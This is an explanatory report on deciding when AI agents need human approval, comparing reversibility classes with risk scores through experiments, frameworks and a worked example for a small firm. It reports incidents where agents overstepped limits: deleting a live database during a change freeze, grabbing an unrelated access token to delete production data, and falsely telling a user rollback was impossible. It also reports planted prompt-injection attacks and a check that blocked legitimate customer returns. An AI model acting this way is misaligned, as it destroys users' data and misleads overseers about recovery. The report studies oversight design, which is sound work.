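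Zhai and colleagues prove this formally, but the proof follows directly from how they define the classes, so it clarifies the point more than it adds evidence for it. A better model makes fewer mistakes, which lowers p, the chance that an action is wrong, but r and k still depend largely on the tools. In the earlier example of deleting customer rows, a backup cut the expected damage from a wrong deletion from $50,000 to $2,690. A better model alone would have to make about 19 times fewer mistakes to achieve the same reduction. A better model might also choose more reversible tools where it has a choice. Even if a model made no mistakes, users could still change their minds and want an action undone.

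Zhai and colleagues also propose a reversibility ratio, the share of the available tools that either change nothing or have an exact undo. Two of the small firm's five tools qualify, reading records and editing drafts (with a version history), so its ratio is 0.4. Soft deletion would raise it to 0.6. They infer that at a ratio of 0.4, at least 60% of the agent's actions would carry unavoidable costs if reversed. But this follows only if the agent uses all its tools equally often. Agents probably read far more often than they send announcements, so a firm would learn more from counting tool calls than counting tools.

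### The small firm's five actions

Under Waghmare and Sufi's definitions, the five actions would fall roughly as follows.

| Action | Class with basic tools | Change to the tool | New class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a record | R0 | None needed | R0 |
| Edit a draft | R4 | Keep earlier versions that the agent can restore | R1 |
| Delete old rows | R4, or R3 if only a contractor can restore the backup | Soft deletion | R1 |
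| Issue a refund | R3 | Separate preparing a refund from paying it | R1 to prepare, R3 to pay |
| Email all customers | R4 | Separate queuing an email from sending it | R1 to queue, R4 to send |

Editing a draft falls in R4 when the program keeps no earlier versions, because overwriting a colleague's corrections then destroys them permanently. The class reflects only that nobody can recover the corrections, not how much they matter.

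The refund is harder to classify. If the money goes to the wrong person, the firm has to ask them or the bank to return it, which makes the refund R3 because recovery depends on an outside process. Lyu and colleagues treat payments as unrecoverable, and Zhai and colleagues say the same of settled payments, which would correspond to R4. If the firm pays refunds as store credit, it may be able to correct the balance itself, which would make them R2 or even R1 as long as the customer hasn't seen or spent the credit. Being able to afford to write off refunds under €50 doesn't make them compensable, because a write-off doesn't recover the money. The judgement that the loss is small belongs in the risk score.

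## Do actions labelled reversible turn out to be recoverable?

When the small firm labels draft edits R1, it is predicting that the agent could restore whatever it overwrites. Waghmare and Sufi tested such predictions by making a change, undoing it and comparing the result with the starting point. The undo worked in the simplest cases, but if a colleague had kept working after the agent's change, the undo sometimes destroyed the colleague's work.

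### Later work by other people

In the first experiment, the software saved a copy of a text file before an agent edited it. A second writer then edited a different paragraph, edited the same line or did nothing. Waghmare and Sufi compared three ways of undoing the agent's edit. The first restored the whole saved file, and the second restored it only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. The third, a three-way merge, compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file to remove the agent's change and keep everyone else's.

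| What happened after the agent's edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Restored | Restored | Restored |
| Colleague edited another paragraph | Colleague's work erased | Nothing undone | Agent's edit removed, colleague's kept |
| Colleague edited the same line | Colleague's work erased | Nothing undone | Nothing undone |

Each result held for all four versions of the test file, but the versions differed only in their characters and line endings, so this is closer to one test repeated four times than to four different tests. In another scenario, the software couldn't save a copy and correctly withheld the agent's edit in all 12 trials, bringing the total to 48 trials.

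Waghmare and Sufi found the same weakness in tools for Git (a version-control program) and SQLite (a small database program). They ran 16 scenarios with six tools, each on two sets of test data, and got identical results when they repeated the runs. In one scenario, an agent saved its changes as a commit (a recorded version of the project), and a colleague then added another commit. The undo removes the latest commit, so it removed the colleague's and left the agent's in place. In another, the agent created a table and someone later added a row to it. Undoing the agent's action deleted the table and the row with it. A firm that tested the undo only by comparing the database before the agent's action and after the undo would have recorded a success, because the two states matched exactly.

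A guard that checks for later changes before undoing anything preserved the colleague's work in all of these cases. But it also left the agent's change in place, so a person would have had to resolve what remained. If the small firm gives its agent a version history for drafts, it needs a guard like this. Even then, the agent can't be sure of undoing an edit without help once a colleague has built on it.

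### Undo commands that leave something behind

Some undo operations did not fully restore the earlier state, even when nobody else was involved. Waghmare and Sufi's registry, their list of tools with draft labels, classes a Git commit as R1 because the soft reset command reverses it. This worked for ordinary commits, but when a commit completed a merge of two lines of work, the reset restored the files and lost the markers that recorded the merge in progress. Git would then treat the next commit as an ordinary one. Deleting a new SQLite table usually restored the old state, but if the table numbered its rows automatically, an empty internal table stayed behind. The leftover table is harmless, and the registry had already classed the tool as R2 because of it.

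Labels can also be too strict. The registry puts SQLite's tool for changing data in R4, since each change is final by the time the tool returns a result. When the researchers saved the old value first, they could write it back, even after someone had edited a different row. If someone had changed the same row, the undo left the newer value in place.

Unsaved text in a web form was the hardest case to label. The researchers typed drafts into a test page, closed the tab and reopened it. The table shows what text was recovered.

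| How the page stored the draft | Chromium and Firefox | Safari |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, nothing saved | Whole draft | Nothing |
| Plain text box, only the first edit saved | Whole draft | First edit |
| Plain text box, every change saved | Whole draft | Whole draft |
| Formatted-text editor, nothing saved | Nothing | Nothing |

Restarting the browser, instead of reopening the tab, lost the unsaved text in Chromium and Firefox too. The researchers operated Safari through its ordinary menus and the other two through automation, so the browsers alone may not explain the differences. Still, the registry gives closing a tab a single label, R3, which is too strict for a page that saves every change and arguably too lenient for one that saves nothing. An agent usually cannot tell which kind of page it is closing.

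These experiments don't give a failure rate. Waghmare and Sufi picked scenarios likely to expose problems, used test files rather than live systems, and never had two people write at the same moment.

### How far do labels agree?

Most firms will rely on labels, since nobody can run an experiment for every tool. Waghmare and Sufi compared their registry with the hints that toolmakers publish, after converting the hints into classes by the rules described earlier. The classes differed for 118 of 481 tools (24.5%). The hints were stricter for 85 and more lenient for 33.

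Many of these differences wouldn't change whether a firm requires approval. If it requires approval for tools labelled R2 or higher, its decision would depend on which set of labels it used for 61 tools. For 41 of them, it would require approval under the hints but not under the registry. For the other 20, it would require approval only under the registry. Those 20 include ten tools labelled R0 in the hints and R4 in the registry.

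In a separate check, Sufi reviewed 150 tools and rated 148. The ratings matched the registry for 75 (51%), were higher for 67 and lower for 6. Agreement was lowest for the tools that the registry classes as restorable, which matter most for unsupervised work. Only one of these 31 tools kept that class in the review. The other 30 moved to R2 or above, so a firm that adopted the review's ratings would have its staff approving nearly every tool that the registry classes as restorable.

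Neither figure is an accuracy rate, because neither comparison includes labels known to be right. The registry's labels are drafts that the researchers wrote with AI help, and a toolmaker's hint may be correct where the registry is mistaken. Some disagreement is automatic because the hints can't express R2, so they differ from the registry's labels for all 13 R2 tools in the comparison.

The review has further problems. Sufi is a coauthor of the paper, and for 139 of the 148 ratings he approved an AI system's suggestions in batches. At least one suggestion was plainly wrong because the AI system overlooked a tool's option to write to a file. The sample also included every R1 and R2 tool but only about a tenth of the R0 tools, where agreement was high. Weighting the results by each class's share of the registry raises agreement from 51% to about 74%.

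The labelling disagreements were about whether an outsider might see a change and who could carry out the recovery, both of which depend on the firm using the tool. A firm can therefore use a published registry as a first draft, but it should check the R1 labels itself before letting an agent act on them.

### Letting software do the undoing

A compensation also has to run correctly when someone needs it. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes software that records every tool call and takes over when one fails. It first retries the call, then looks for an alternative tool. If neither works, it compensates for the earlier actions in reverse order, as a saga does. A developer can specify which tool reverses which, or the software can use a model to determine this.

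The most relevant test required an agent to book flights for three people. The researchers rigged the third booking to fail, so the agent had to cancel the first two. RAC did so in two of three attempts. SagaLLM, an earlier system that plans its compensations in advance, succeeded once, and an ordinary agent never did, with or without instructions on how to recover. With a stronger model, GPT-5.4, all four setups failed every time.

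Three attempts are too few to show that the stronger model was worse at this. If both models were equally good with RAC, there would still be a one-in-five chance that both successes came from the weaker one. But cancelling two bookings is about as simple as a multi-step undo can be, so the result is still discouraging for a firm that planned to rely on automatic compensation.

RAC did better on easier work. In simulated airline customer service, it succeeded in 97% of runs, compared with 82% for an ordinary agent. Runs in which the agent properly declined the task also counted as successes.

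Two of RAC's design choices would worry the small firm. First, if RAC can't find a compensation for a tool, it assumes the tool has no side effects. Perera and colleagues chose this because raising an error for every tool without an inverse would interrupt harmless operations, such as printing text on a screen. But a mistaken email has no inverse either, so RAC would skip it and reverse everything around it. Waghmare and Sufi make the opposite assumption and class an unknown tool as R4. Second, RAC always rolls back the whole task, including steps that were fine.

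Finally, RAC starts only when something detects a failure. A refund to the wrong Maria Jensen goes through without an error, so RAC would not reverse it unless the firm had written a check that catches such mistakes.

### Deletions in live systems

In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur who was testing the product. According to Fortune (2025), the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, and Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes. The agent told him that a rollback wouldn't work. Lemkin's posts, which LatestLY reproduced, say he was told that every version of the database had been destroyed. He tried the rollback anyway and recovered the data.

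The Stack pointed out that Replit had documented that a rollback would reverse database changes, although the documentation described the development environment and this database was live. Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's answer. A less persistent user might have started rebuilding the data by hand. An agent's answer about whether its mistake is reversible is therefore poor evidence. Someone should check it against the documentation or, better, try the recovery on a copy.

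An agent made a more dangerous kind of mistake in April 2026 by wrongly assuming that a deletion would do little damage. Cursor, the programming agent used by PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms, was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with login credentials. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database at Railway, the company's hosting provider. PocketOS's founder, Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups, because Railway kept them in the same volume. The newest backup he could still use was three months old.

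A user who made the same deletion on Railway's dashboard could undo it for 48 hours. The agent instead used the API, the interface for other programs, where deletion took effect immediately. Railway also kept off-site copies in case of disasters such as the loss of a data centre, as its employee Abdelwahab explained in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). By then PocketOS had been disrupted for more than a day. Drivers had arrived to collect cars that the rental firms had no record of, and Crane had spent a day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories and emails.

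PocketOS could hardly have known in advance that its data was recoverable. Less than two weeks earlier, another Railway customer had deleted the wrong volume through the API (antjanlaban, 2026, in *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent, and nobody in the thread mentioned off-site copies. After the PocketOS case, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that customers would also be able to undo API deletions for 48 hours.

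The new protection covers deletion of a volume but not changes to the data inside it. A customer who had destroyed business records with a database command asked for the same recovery that PocketOS had received (docrocket-mad, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*). The accepted answer was that Railway couldn't reverse individual commands unless the customer had made backups. Deleting every row in a volume would look to the small firm like the same mistake as deleting the volume, but without backups, only the volume deletion could be undone.

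Alexey Grigorev, who runs online courses, lost his backups in a similar way in February 2026. He had let Claude Code operate Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud infrastructure. The agent was supposed to remove some duplicates, but it was using a file that described the live system, so it destroyed the live system instead, including a database with two and a half years of students' work. Grigorev's account (alexeyondata, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*) says that the automatic backups disappeared too. AWS, his cloud provider, found a copy that he couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. Fortune (2026) also reported the case.

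All three owners got their data back, but this doesn't mean that most deletions end well. These cases are public because the owners chose to write about them, and nobody has counted the ones that stayed private. In two of the three, recovery depended on the provider's staff, so the right class for the deletion was R3 at best, and a firm that chose R1 because it counted on its own backups would have been wrong.

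In the earlier example, the small firm's agent could delete old customer rows without approval because there was a backup. But if the chance of recovery is below about 71%, asking for approval is worth the $2 cost. If nine test restores in a row succeed, the firm can be 95% confident that the chance is higher than that, but only for the kind of loss the tests imitate. For example, restoring a backup while the original database still exists wouldn't reveal whether deleting the database also deletes the backup.

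### Does a reversibility gate stop the right actions?

Even accurate labels would be of limited use if most harmful actions were reversible, or if agents had to ask for approval so often that people approved everything. To examine this, Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs of agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, in simulated workplaces and customer service. They counted the calls that would have needed approval under different rules.

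In 1,209 of the runs, the agent did ordinary work. In the other 949, someone had planted malicious instructions for the agent to find. The attack succeeded in 47 of those, and the researchers could identify the harmful action in 29 of the 47.

| Rule for asking | Harmful actions stopped | Requests in ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|
| High-severity actions only | 9 of 29 | 1,087 |
| Anything that changes something | 18 of 29 | 1,895 |
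| Reversibility classes, tracking what the agent has read | 29 of 29 | 1,904 |
| The same, but treating web reads as ordinary reads | 18 of 29 | 1,891 |

The reversibility gate stopped all 29. As the last row shows, its entire gain of 11 came from treating a web page fetch as a possible leak once the agent has read data. Without this, the gate did almost exactly what the much simpler rule of asking before every change would have done. All 11 cases came from a single simulated workplace chat. A firm could probably get the same benefit by adding one rule about web access to the simpler method.

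The gate didn't reduce approval requests either. It produced about 1.6 requests per ordinary run, nine more in total than the simpler rule. Prior-state capture, which should let an agent do more on its own, removed one of 1,904 requests, because few ordinary tasks involved adding to a private file. The high-severity rule produced 43% fewer requests than the gate but stopped fewer than a third of the harmful actions.

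The perfect score is also uncertain, because 29 successes in 29 cases are compatible with a miss rate of up to about 10% by the earlier formula for a clean record. The researchers also left out the 18 successful attacks that they couldn't tie to a particular action. A replay can't show what happens after the gate stops a call. The harm still occurs if a person then approves the call, as most of Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands.

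### POLAR and task success

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with live agents. POLAR blocks a call unless it finds a good enough way to undo it. They gave six models 50 customer-service tasks in each of three fields and ran each task three times, with and without the check. The table shows the change in average score (on a scale from 0 to 100), with the two strongest models at the bottom.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
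|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +11 | −10 | +4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +18 | +3 | +5 |
| Nemotron 9B | +11 | −3 | −5 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | +11 | −3 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | −7 | −24 | +2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −12 | −21 | −6 |

Scores improved in 8 of the 18 pairings. When Kang and colleagues compared matching runs, four of the gains and four of the losses were clearly larger than chance would explain. The weaker models gained on airline tasks, probably because they make many wrong changes and blocking those leaves the bookings as they were. The stronger models lost in five of their six pairings. With gpt-oss-120B, the check cut the retail score from 46 to 21. It blocked 150 attempted returns and 103 attempted exchanges, though customers legitimately ask for both.

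Changes in the score don't show whether POLAR prevented harm. If POLAR blocks a return that the customer wanted, the score falls even though no harm was prevented. If it blocks a disastrous action in a task that the agent was going to fail anyway, the score stays the same even though harm was prevented. To measure prevented harm, someone would have to judge what each of the 1,745 blocked calls would have done, and Kang and colleagues had no such judgements. They also never ran the undo sequences that POLAR found, so the test provides no evidence on whether those would have worked.

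It isn't clear that checking for a way to undo each action produced the gains. In a separate set of runs with Qwen3-8B on airline tasks, the full method raised the score by 8.0 points. The researchers then restricted the check to exact inverses, which no airline tool has, so it blocked nearly every change the agent attempted. That version raised the score by 8.7 points.

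## Where do the two criteria disagree, and how can they be combined?

If reversibility were simply a better measure than risk, a firm could drop the risk score and require approval only for actions that are hard to undo. A contributor to an OWASP project on threats to agents proposed roughly this in 2026, arguing that risk and impact are estimates, whereas reversibility is "an intrinsic, deterministic property of the action".

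There is a good case for this view. A risk score requires a judgement about how often the agent is wrong and how bad a mistake would be, and both can change when the firm switches models or an attacker targets the agent. Deciding whether the agent can restore a deleted row takes much less guesswork. The firm can test this by deleting a row from a copy of the database, running the undo and comparing the results. No similar test can confirm a score of 4 out of 10, and showing that an error happens less than once in 1,000 actions would take about 3,000 checked actions. An undo also works equally well whether the agent misread an instruction or obeyed one that an attacker had hidden in an email, provided the attacker can't reach the backups.

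Once a firm has its labels, classification can be mechanical. Waghmare and Sufi's software uses no model to classify a call, and it gave the expected class in all 738 of their checks. But they derived the expected classes from the same rules the software follows, so the checks couldn't reveal a bad rule, and writing the rules and labels still took judgement.

The word "intrinsic" is the proposal's weak point, because the same command to delete old rows can be R1, R3 or R4, depending on who can restore them and whether anyone kept a copy. At Railway, it also mattered whether the customer had used the dashboard or the API. Waghmare and Sufi therefore classify each call for a stated environment and a stated "principal", the party whose authority to carry out the recovery is considered.

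Someone also has to decide which differences matter. When Waghmare and Sufi tested whether Git had returned to its earlier state, they compared files, staged changes and merge markers but ignored timestamps and Git's log of past positions. This was a sensible choice. Compensation requires a more obvious choice, since R2 allows any limited difference that the principal accepts. Manson (2007) distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of "irreversible" and considers whether each is purely descriptive or partly a value judgement. Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs only forwards. Someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets that afternoon back, so calling any action reversible means deciding that the lost time doesn't matter.

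A more defensible claim is that reversibility is easier to test than risk, once the firm has specified the system, the authority, the deadline and the differences it cares about. The proposal's rule for longer tasks also needs revision, because it bases approval on the least reversible action the agent could take during the task. The small firm's agent can always send an email, so the rule, read literally, would require approval for every task.

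### Both properties in a million tool calls

Anthropic's study of 998,481 tool calls estimated both risk and reversibility. Claude scored each call's risk from 1 to 10 and judged about 0.8% of the calls irreversible. Anthropic also grouped similar calls and published average risk scores for some groups. It didn't publish each group's reversibility, so the last column below is inferred from the group descriptions.

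| Group of actions | Average risk score | Could anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Send meeting reminders | 1.7 | No, though a correction may help |
| Trade cryptocurrency | 2.2 | Only by trading again at a new price |
| Deploy fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | Usually, by restoring the old version |
| Retrieve and display patient records | 4.4 | There is no change to undo |
| Move reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | Yes, if there has been no accident |

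A firm that required approval for scores above 4 would stop the agent from retrieving patient records but let it send reminders. A firm that required approval only for irreversible actions would do the opposite.

The scores can't show where to put the threshold. Claude assigned them using its general judgement rather than fixed criteria for each level, and Anthropic treats them as comparative. They are evidence that Claude rates displaying patient records as riskier than sending reminders, but not that 4 is a sensible limit. Anthropic warns that some of the actions may be simulations. It couldn't tell whether the trades happened, and it believes that many of the apparent data thefts were safety tests. An average score for reminders also hides the occasional one that reveals a confidential meeting to the wrong person.

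A reversibility rule may interrupt people far more often than the 0.8% figure suggests, which would weaken one of the arguments for the OWASP proposal. Waghmare and Sufi's gate required approval for 1,904 of 8,761 ordinary calls, or 22%. However, their gate also stopped actions that someone could compensate for or recover with difficulty, and the runs they replayed included a lot of office work and customer service, whereas Anthropic's sample was heavy in software work. A firm should count its own calls before relying on either figure.

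### Five kinds of disagreement

Sending a meeting reminder is irreversible but usually trivial. Waghmare and Sufi would put a reminder to an outsider in R4. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which describes software for agents that operate apps through their screens, treats a mistaken notification as compensable because the agent can follow it with a cancellation. Neither class reflects how little is at stake. If one reminder in 1,000 is wrong and the mistake wastes $20 of someone's time, a reviewer who catches 13.6% of mistakes saves an average of about a quarter of a cent per reminder.

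An outage may be serious even if it is easy to reverse. Suppose the small firm's agent changes a setting and its website stops taking orders. Anyone can change the setting back for $10 of work, but the firm loses $500 an hour until somebody notices. The cost of undoing, k in the earlier rule for when to ask, has to include this interim loss. If one such change in 100 is wrong, asking first is worth about a cent when somebody notices the error at once, but about $4 when it takes six hours. PocketOS suffered such losses before it got its data back.

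Waghmare and Sufi address part of this problem by classifying any change to a service's availability as R3, but this adds a judgement about severity to a scale of recoverability.

Reading private data can do harm without changing anything. Zhai and colleagues separate an agent's state into the information it holds and the changes it has made to the outside world, and note that a developer can always roll back the information by cutting the end off the agent's context. That removes a patient's record from the agent, but someone may already have seen the record on a screen. Waghmare and Sufi's session tracking would make it harder for the agent to send the record elsewhere later, but it wouldn't help if the user weren't allowed to see the record in the first place. The firm therefore needs to check who is asking before the agent reads anything.

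Many small, reversible steps can add up to a large effect. An agent might update the prices of 3,000 products one at a time, saving each old price first. Each change is easy to undo and would get a low risk score. But if the agent misplaces the decimal point in every new price, customers may place hundreds of orders before anyone restores the old prices. Neither criterion would flag this problem if the gate checks each call separately. Anthropic's study has the same limitation because it scored calls in isolation. Limiting the number of price changes per hour would help more than scoring each change more accurately.

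Finally, an action can be harmless and easy to undo but still unauthorised. Suppose a colleague tells the agent to leave a draft alone, and the agent rewrites it anyway. The draft has a version history, so the edit is R1, and its risk score is probably low. Kang and colleagues state that POLAR's score measures recoverability, not user authorisation. In one setting, POLAR approves a call it would otherwise block if the user's recent messages contain a word of agreement. Kang and colleagues haven't validated this method and warn that it may mishandle negation in other languages. It could presumably also treat "yes, that's my address" as consent to a cancellation.

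OpenAI's enterprise security guidance, published after its 2023 paper on governing agents, calls for authorisation controls that still work when an agent is mistaken or misaligned. Permission therefore needs its own check, and it makes sense to run that check first, because a forbidden action doesn't need a risk score.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists have a more general argument for favouring reversible actions. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered projects whose environmental costs were uncertain. If a developer leaves land alone, someone can still build on it later, but nobody can restore it after it has been built on. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, restate the argument as a choice over two periods. This two-period choice also describes the permanent deletion of old customer rows.

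Suppose deleting the rows now saves the small firm an amount B over the next month. There is a chance g that the rows will prove useless, in which case their absence saves the firm a further G after that. Otherwise the firm turns out to need them and loses H. By the end of the month it will know which. Its two options are worth, on average:

- **Delete now:** B + gG − (1 − g)H
- **Wait a month, then decide:** gG

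If the firm waits, it deletes the rows only when they are useless, so it never suffers the loss H. Waiting is better when

**(1 − g)H > B**

Let B be $100, g 90%, G $1,000 and H $5,000. Deleting now is worth $500 on average, and waiting is worth $900. A firm that ignored what it might learn would assume it was going to delete the rows next month regardless, so it would value waiting at only $400 and delete them now. The difference between $900 and $400 is the quasi-option value, which the OECD describes as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision.

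A simple risk score leaves out quasi-option value because it replaces an uncertain loss with its average. Fisher and Hanemann warn that this leads to mistakes when a decision can wait until more is known. But they also agree with one of Arrow and Fisher's critics that a proper analysis already includes quasi-option value, so it shouldn't be added as a separate benefit. If the estimate already allows for what the firm will learn by waiting, adding a penalty for irreversibility would count that value twice.

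Sunstein's earlier article, *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), recommends paying to keep an option open when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is. Risk scores are also least reliable in these cases. The small firm sends announcements too rarely to have a track record, so knowing that nobody can recall the emails is more useful than guessing the probability of a mistake.

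Waiting has value only if somebody learns something in the meantime. Suppose the firm waits by sending the deletion to a manager who catches 13.6% of mistakes. Waiting is now worth $468 on average, less than the $500 from deleting immediately. If a reviewer catches a fraction q of mistakes, waiting is better only when q(1 − g)H > B. This is the earlier rule for when to ask, applied to an irreversible action, with B as the cost of asking.

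Arrow and Fisher's argument allows some irreversible actions. In the example, the firm should delete the rows if that saved more than $500 in the first month, even though it could learn more by waiting. Sunstein adds that delay causes irreversible losses too. If an oil project starts five years late, nobody gets the oil when they otherwise would have. Similarly, a customer who needs an answer before a flight can't use one that the manager approves the next morning.

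Sometimes people can learn only by acting. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of drilling exploratory wells to learn whether there is enough oil to sell, and they accept that this strengthens the case for some development. The small firm could send its announcement to 20 customers first. It couldn't unsend those emails either, but the replies might reveal a wrong price before it sends several thousand more.

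### Ghanem's five criteria

Ghanem's framework sets a maximum level of autonomy for each kind of action in software security. At L0, a person does the work. At L1, the machine advises, and a person decides and acts. At L2, the machine acts after a person approves. At L3, it acts alone within an action envelope while a person can veto it. At L4, it acts alone, and people find out afterwards, if at all.

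The maximum level depends on five things:

- **Consequence:** how severe the harm is if the action is wrong.
- **Reversibility:** whether anyone can undo the action, and how quickly.
- **Time pressure:** whether the decision has to come before a competent person could review it.
- **Verifiability:** whether there is a check independent of the model that is acting, preferably a fixed rule or a proof.
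- **Adversarial exposure:** whether an attacker could influence the action's inputs, or whether the action alters the models and checks themselves.

| Maximum level | Conditions |
|---|---|
| L4 | Fast automatic undo, low consequence, a strong independent check and low exposure |
| L3 | All but one of the L4 conditions, or a good undo or check when there is no time for review |
| L2 | High consequence or poor reversibility, with enough time for an informed review |
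| L1 | A weak independent check, combined with high consequence or high exposure |
| Always a human decision | Changing the envelope, accepting the remaining risk, replacing a model or disabling a control |

Ghanem calls reversibility the most important criterion because it "converts an error into a cost", but reversibility alone doesn't determine the level. For example, the website setting has serious consequences, but the agent can change it at L3 if the setting meets the other L4 conditions. The rule is less clear about meeting reminders. A reminder may fail only the reversibility condition, which would also allow L3, but Ghanem describes the L3 envelope as a set of reversible actions. Reminders also meet the conditions for L2, so a firm would have to decide for itself whether they need approval.

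Refunds show what the other criteria add. Customers write the requests, so exposure is high. If the only check is a similar model's rating of whether a request sounds genuine, the maximum is L1, and the manager pays the refund herself. If software can confirm that the amount and the card match a past order, verifiability is high and the refund moves to L2, so the agent pays once she approves. If the firm then switches to store credit that it can take back automatically, exposure is the only remaining problem with a small refund, so the agent could issue it alone at L3.

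When an action is irreversible and can't wait for a person, Ghanem would make it unavailable to the agent. That is easy to accept for a large payment, but the rule also covers irreversible messages that are urgent, such as a warning to customers that criminals are using the firm's name. The firm would need to prepare such a message in advance or have a person available to send it.

The paper reports no experiment. It also leaves each organisation to decide what counts as low or high, so two firms could follow the same rule and give the same action different levels. Still, unlike a single score, the rule shows a firm which change would justify more autonomy. For the refund, the firm would first need a better way to check it, then an easier way to reverse it.

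### Simpler combinations

OpenAI's 2023 guidance by Shavit and colleagues already combined the two criteria in its example of a large, irreversible payment. But it left open how to decide which other actions need approval, and how that decision should depend on the model's measured reliability.

AWS's three tiers give a definite answer for each combination of risk and reversibility:

| | Reversible | Irreversible |
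|---|---|---|
| **Low risk** | Act alone | Ask first |
| **Medium risk** | Act and notify | Ask first |
| **High risk** | Ask first | Ask first |

This gives the firm some protection when one of the two judgements is wrong. The agent still has to ask if someone scores the risk of an irreversible action too low or wrongly labels a high-risk action reversible. The drawback is the extra approvals in the right-hand column, even for meeting reminders. Compensable actions also have no assigned tier.

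*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a similar gate, which first blocks forbidden actions, then allows those on a low-risk list, and sends the rest to a person. The paper also classifies actions by reversibility and impact, and warns that very coarse classes block safe actions while very fine ones become a burden to maintain. AWS's version is probably too coarse for a firm that sends a lot of routine email, but splitting its "irreversible" class into minor and serious actions would fix most of that.

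### A simulated comparison

There is little direct evidence on which combination works best. In *CASEL* (2026), Zhang, Shen and colleagues compared several rules in a simulation. Each run had 20 actions. Across all runs, 58% of actions only read data, 28% were reversible changes and 14% were irreversible. A rule could let an action proceed, have software verify it, try it first in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the system) or ask a person to approve it. The sandbox was available only for reversible changes, and human approval only for irreversible actions with serious estimated consequences.

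All the rules in the table used the same amount of computing for checks. A run counted as harmful if it contained at least one mistake with serious consequences.

| How the rule chose | Harmful runs | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of error | 14.8% | 6.9% |
| Consequence | 4.4% | 13.8% |
| Chance of error × consequence | 5.8% | 12.6% |
| Lowest combined cost | 7.0% | 8.7% |
| Lowest combined cost, with software verification only | 15.5% | 0% |

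For each possible check, the combined-cost rule added up the expected remaining harm, the computing cost and the cost of interrupting a person, then picked the option with the lowest total. It allowed slightly more harmful runs than multiplying the chance of error by its consequence, but sent about 30% fewer actions to a person. Which is better depends on how much the firm values its reviewers' time. Ranking by the chance of error alone did badly because it used checks on mistakes that hardly mattered.

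Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the combined rule's gain to matching the check to the action's reversibility, because harmful runs more than doubled without this matching. But the version in the last row also lacked the sandbox and human approval, the strongest checks. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from knowing an action's reversibility and how much came from having better checks.

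The results also depend on how well the checks work, which Zhang and colleagues assumed rather than measured. Their simulation assumes that human approval removes 96% of failures, but people in Anthropic's experiment refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. When Zhang and colleagues halved the effectiveness of every check, harmful runs rose from 7% to 21% under the combined rule, compared with 24% when ranking by the chance of error. The combined rule's lead shrank from about 8 percentage points to 3.

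They also found that giving each run a risk budget made things worse, although it seems a natural way to handle many small steps. With the same spending on checks, harmful runs rose from 7.0% to 11.8%, because once the agent had used up the budget, the rule used checks on low-risk actions late in the run. This isn't evidence against simple limits on refunds or price changes, because the simulation added up the harm from individual mistakes and so left out steps that are safe alone but damaging together. It also assumed that reading data rarely does much harm, so it doesn't cover the case of the patient records.

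The simulation's most useful idea is that reversibility can determine which check to use. Software can try a price change on a copy of the website and compare the results. An email that has to reach real customers can't be tested this way, so the firm has to check the text and the recipients before sending it.

### Three rules for the small firm

The small firm could combine the criteria as follows:

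1. **Check permission.** Block the action if the person asking, the data, the recipient or the running total is outside the limits the firm has set.
2. **Estimate the average loss.** Multiply the chance of a mistake by the damage it would do, allowing for an undo that the firm has tested and for any harm before the undo.
3. **Ask if the average loss is above a threshold.** If nobody can make a reasonable estimate, ask before an irreversible action, and try a reversible one on a copy or a small batch.

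The table compares this with a rule based only on a risk score and one based only on reversibility. The risk score is the average loss before any undo, and the rule uses the earlier threshold of $5. The reversibility rule lets the agent act alone on R0 and R1. The amounts are illustrative, and the classes assume the firm has added version history for drafts and soft deletion for customer rows.

| Action | Average loss before any undo | Class | Score only | Reversibility only | Combined rule |
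|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read one record | $0.50 | R0 | Act | Act | Act, if the person asking may see it |
| Read every record | $50 | R0 | Ask | Act | Ask |
| Edit a draft | $0.50 | R1 | Act | Act | Act |
| Delete old rows | $50 | R1 | Ask | Act | Act and notify |
| Refund $40 | $0.40 | R3 | Act | Ask | Act, if the card and amount match an order |
| Reply to one customer | $0.10 | R4 | Act | Ask | Act, up to a daily limit |
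| Email all customers | $50 | R4 | Ask | Ask | Ask |

The two single-criterion rules disagree on four of the seven actions. Each requires approval for three, but the reversibility rule would create much more work. If the agent sends 50 replies a day, that rule requires at least 50 approvals a day, while the score rule requires approval only for unusual actions.

Under the combined rule, the manager approves two of the seven actions. The agent can make the deletion without asking because an undo as good as the backup in the earlier example cuts the average loss from $50 to $2.69. If the undo works only half the time, the average loss is about $25, so the agent should ask.

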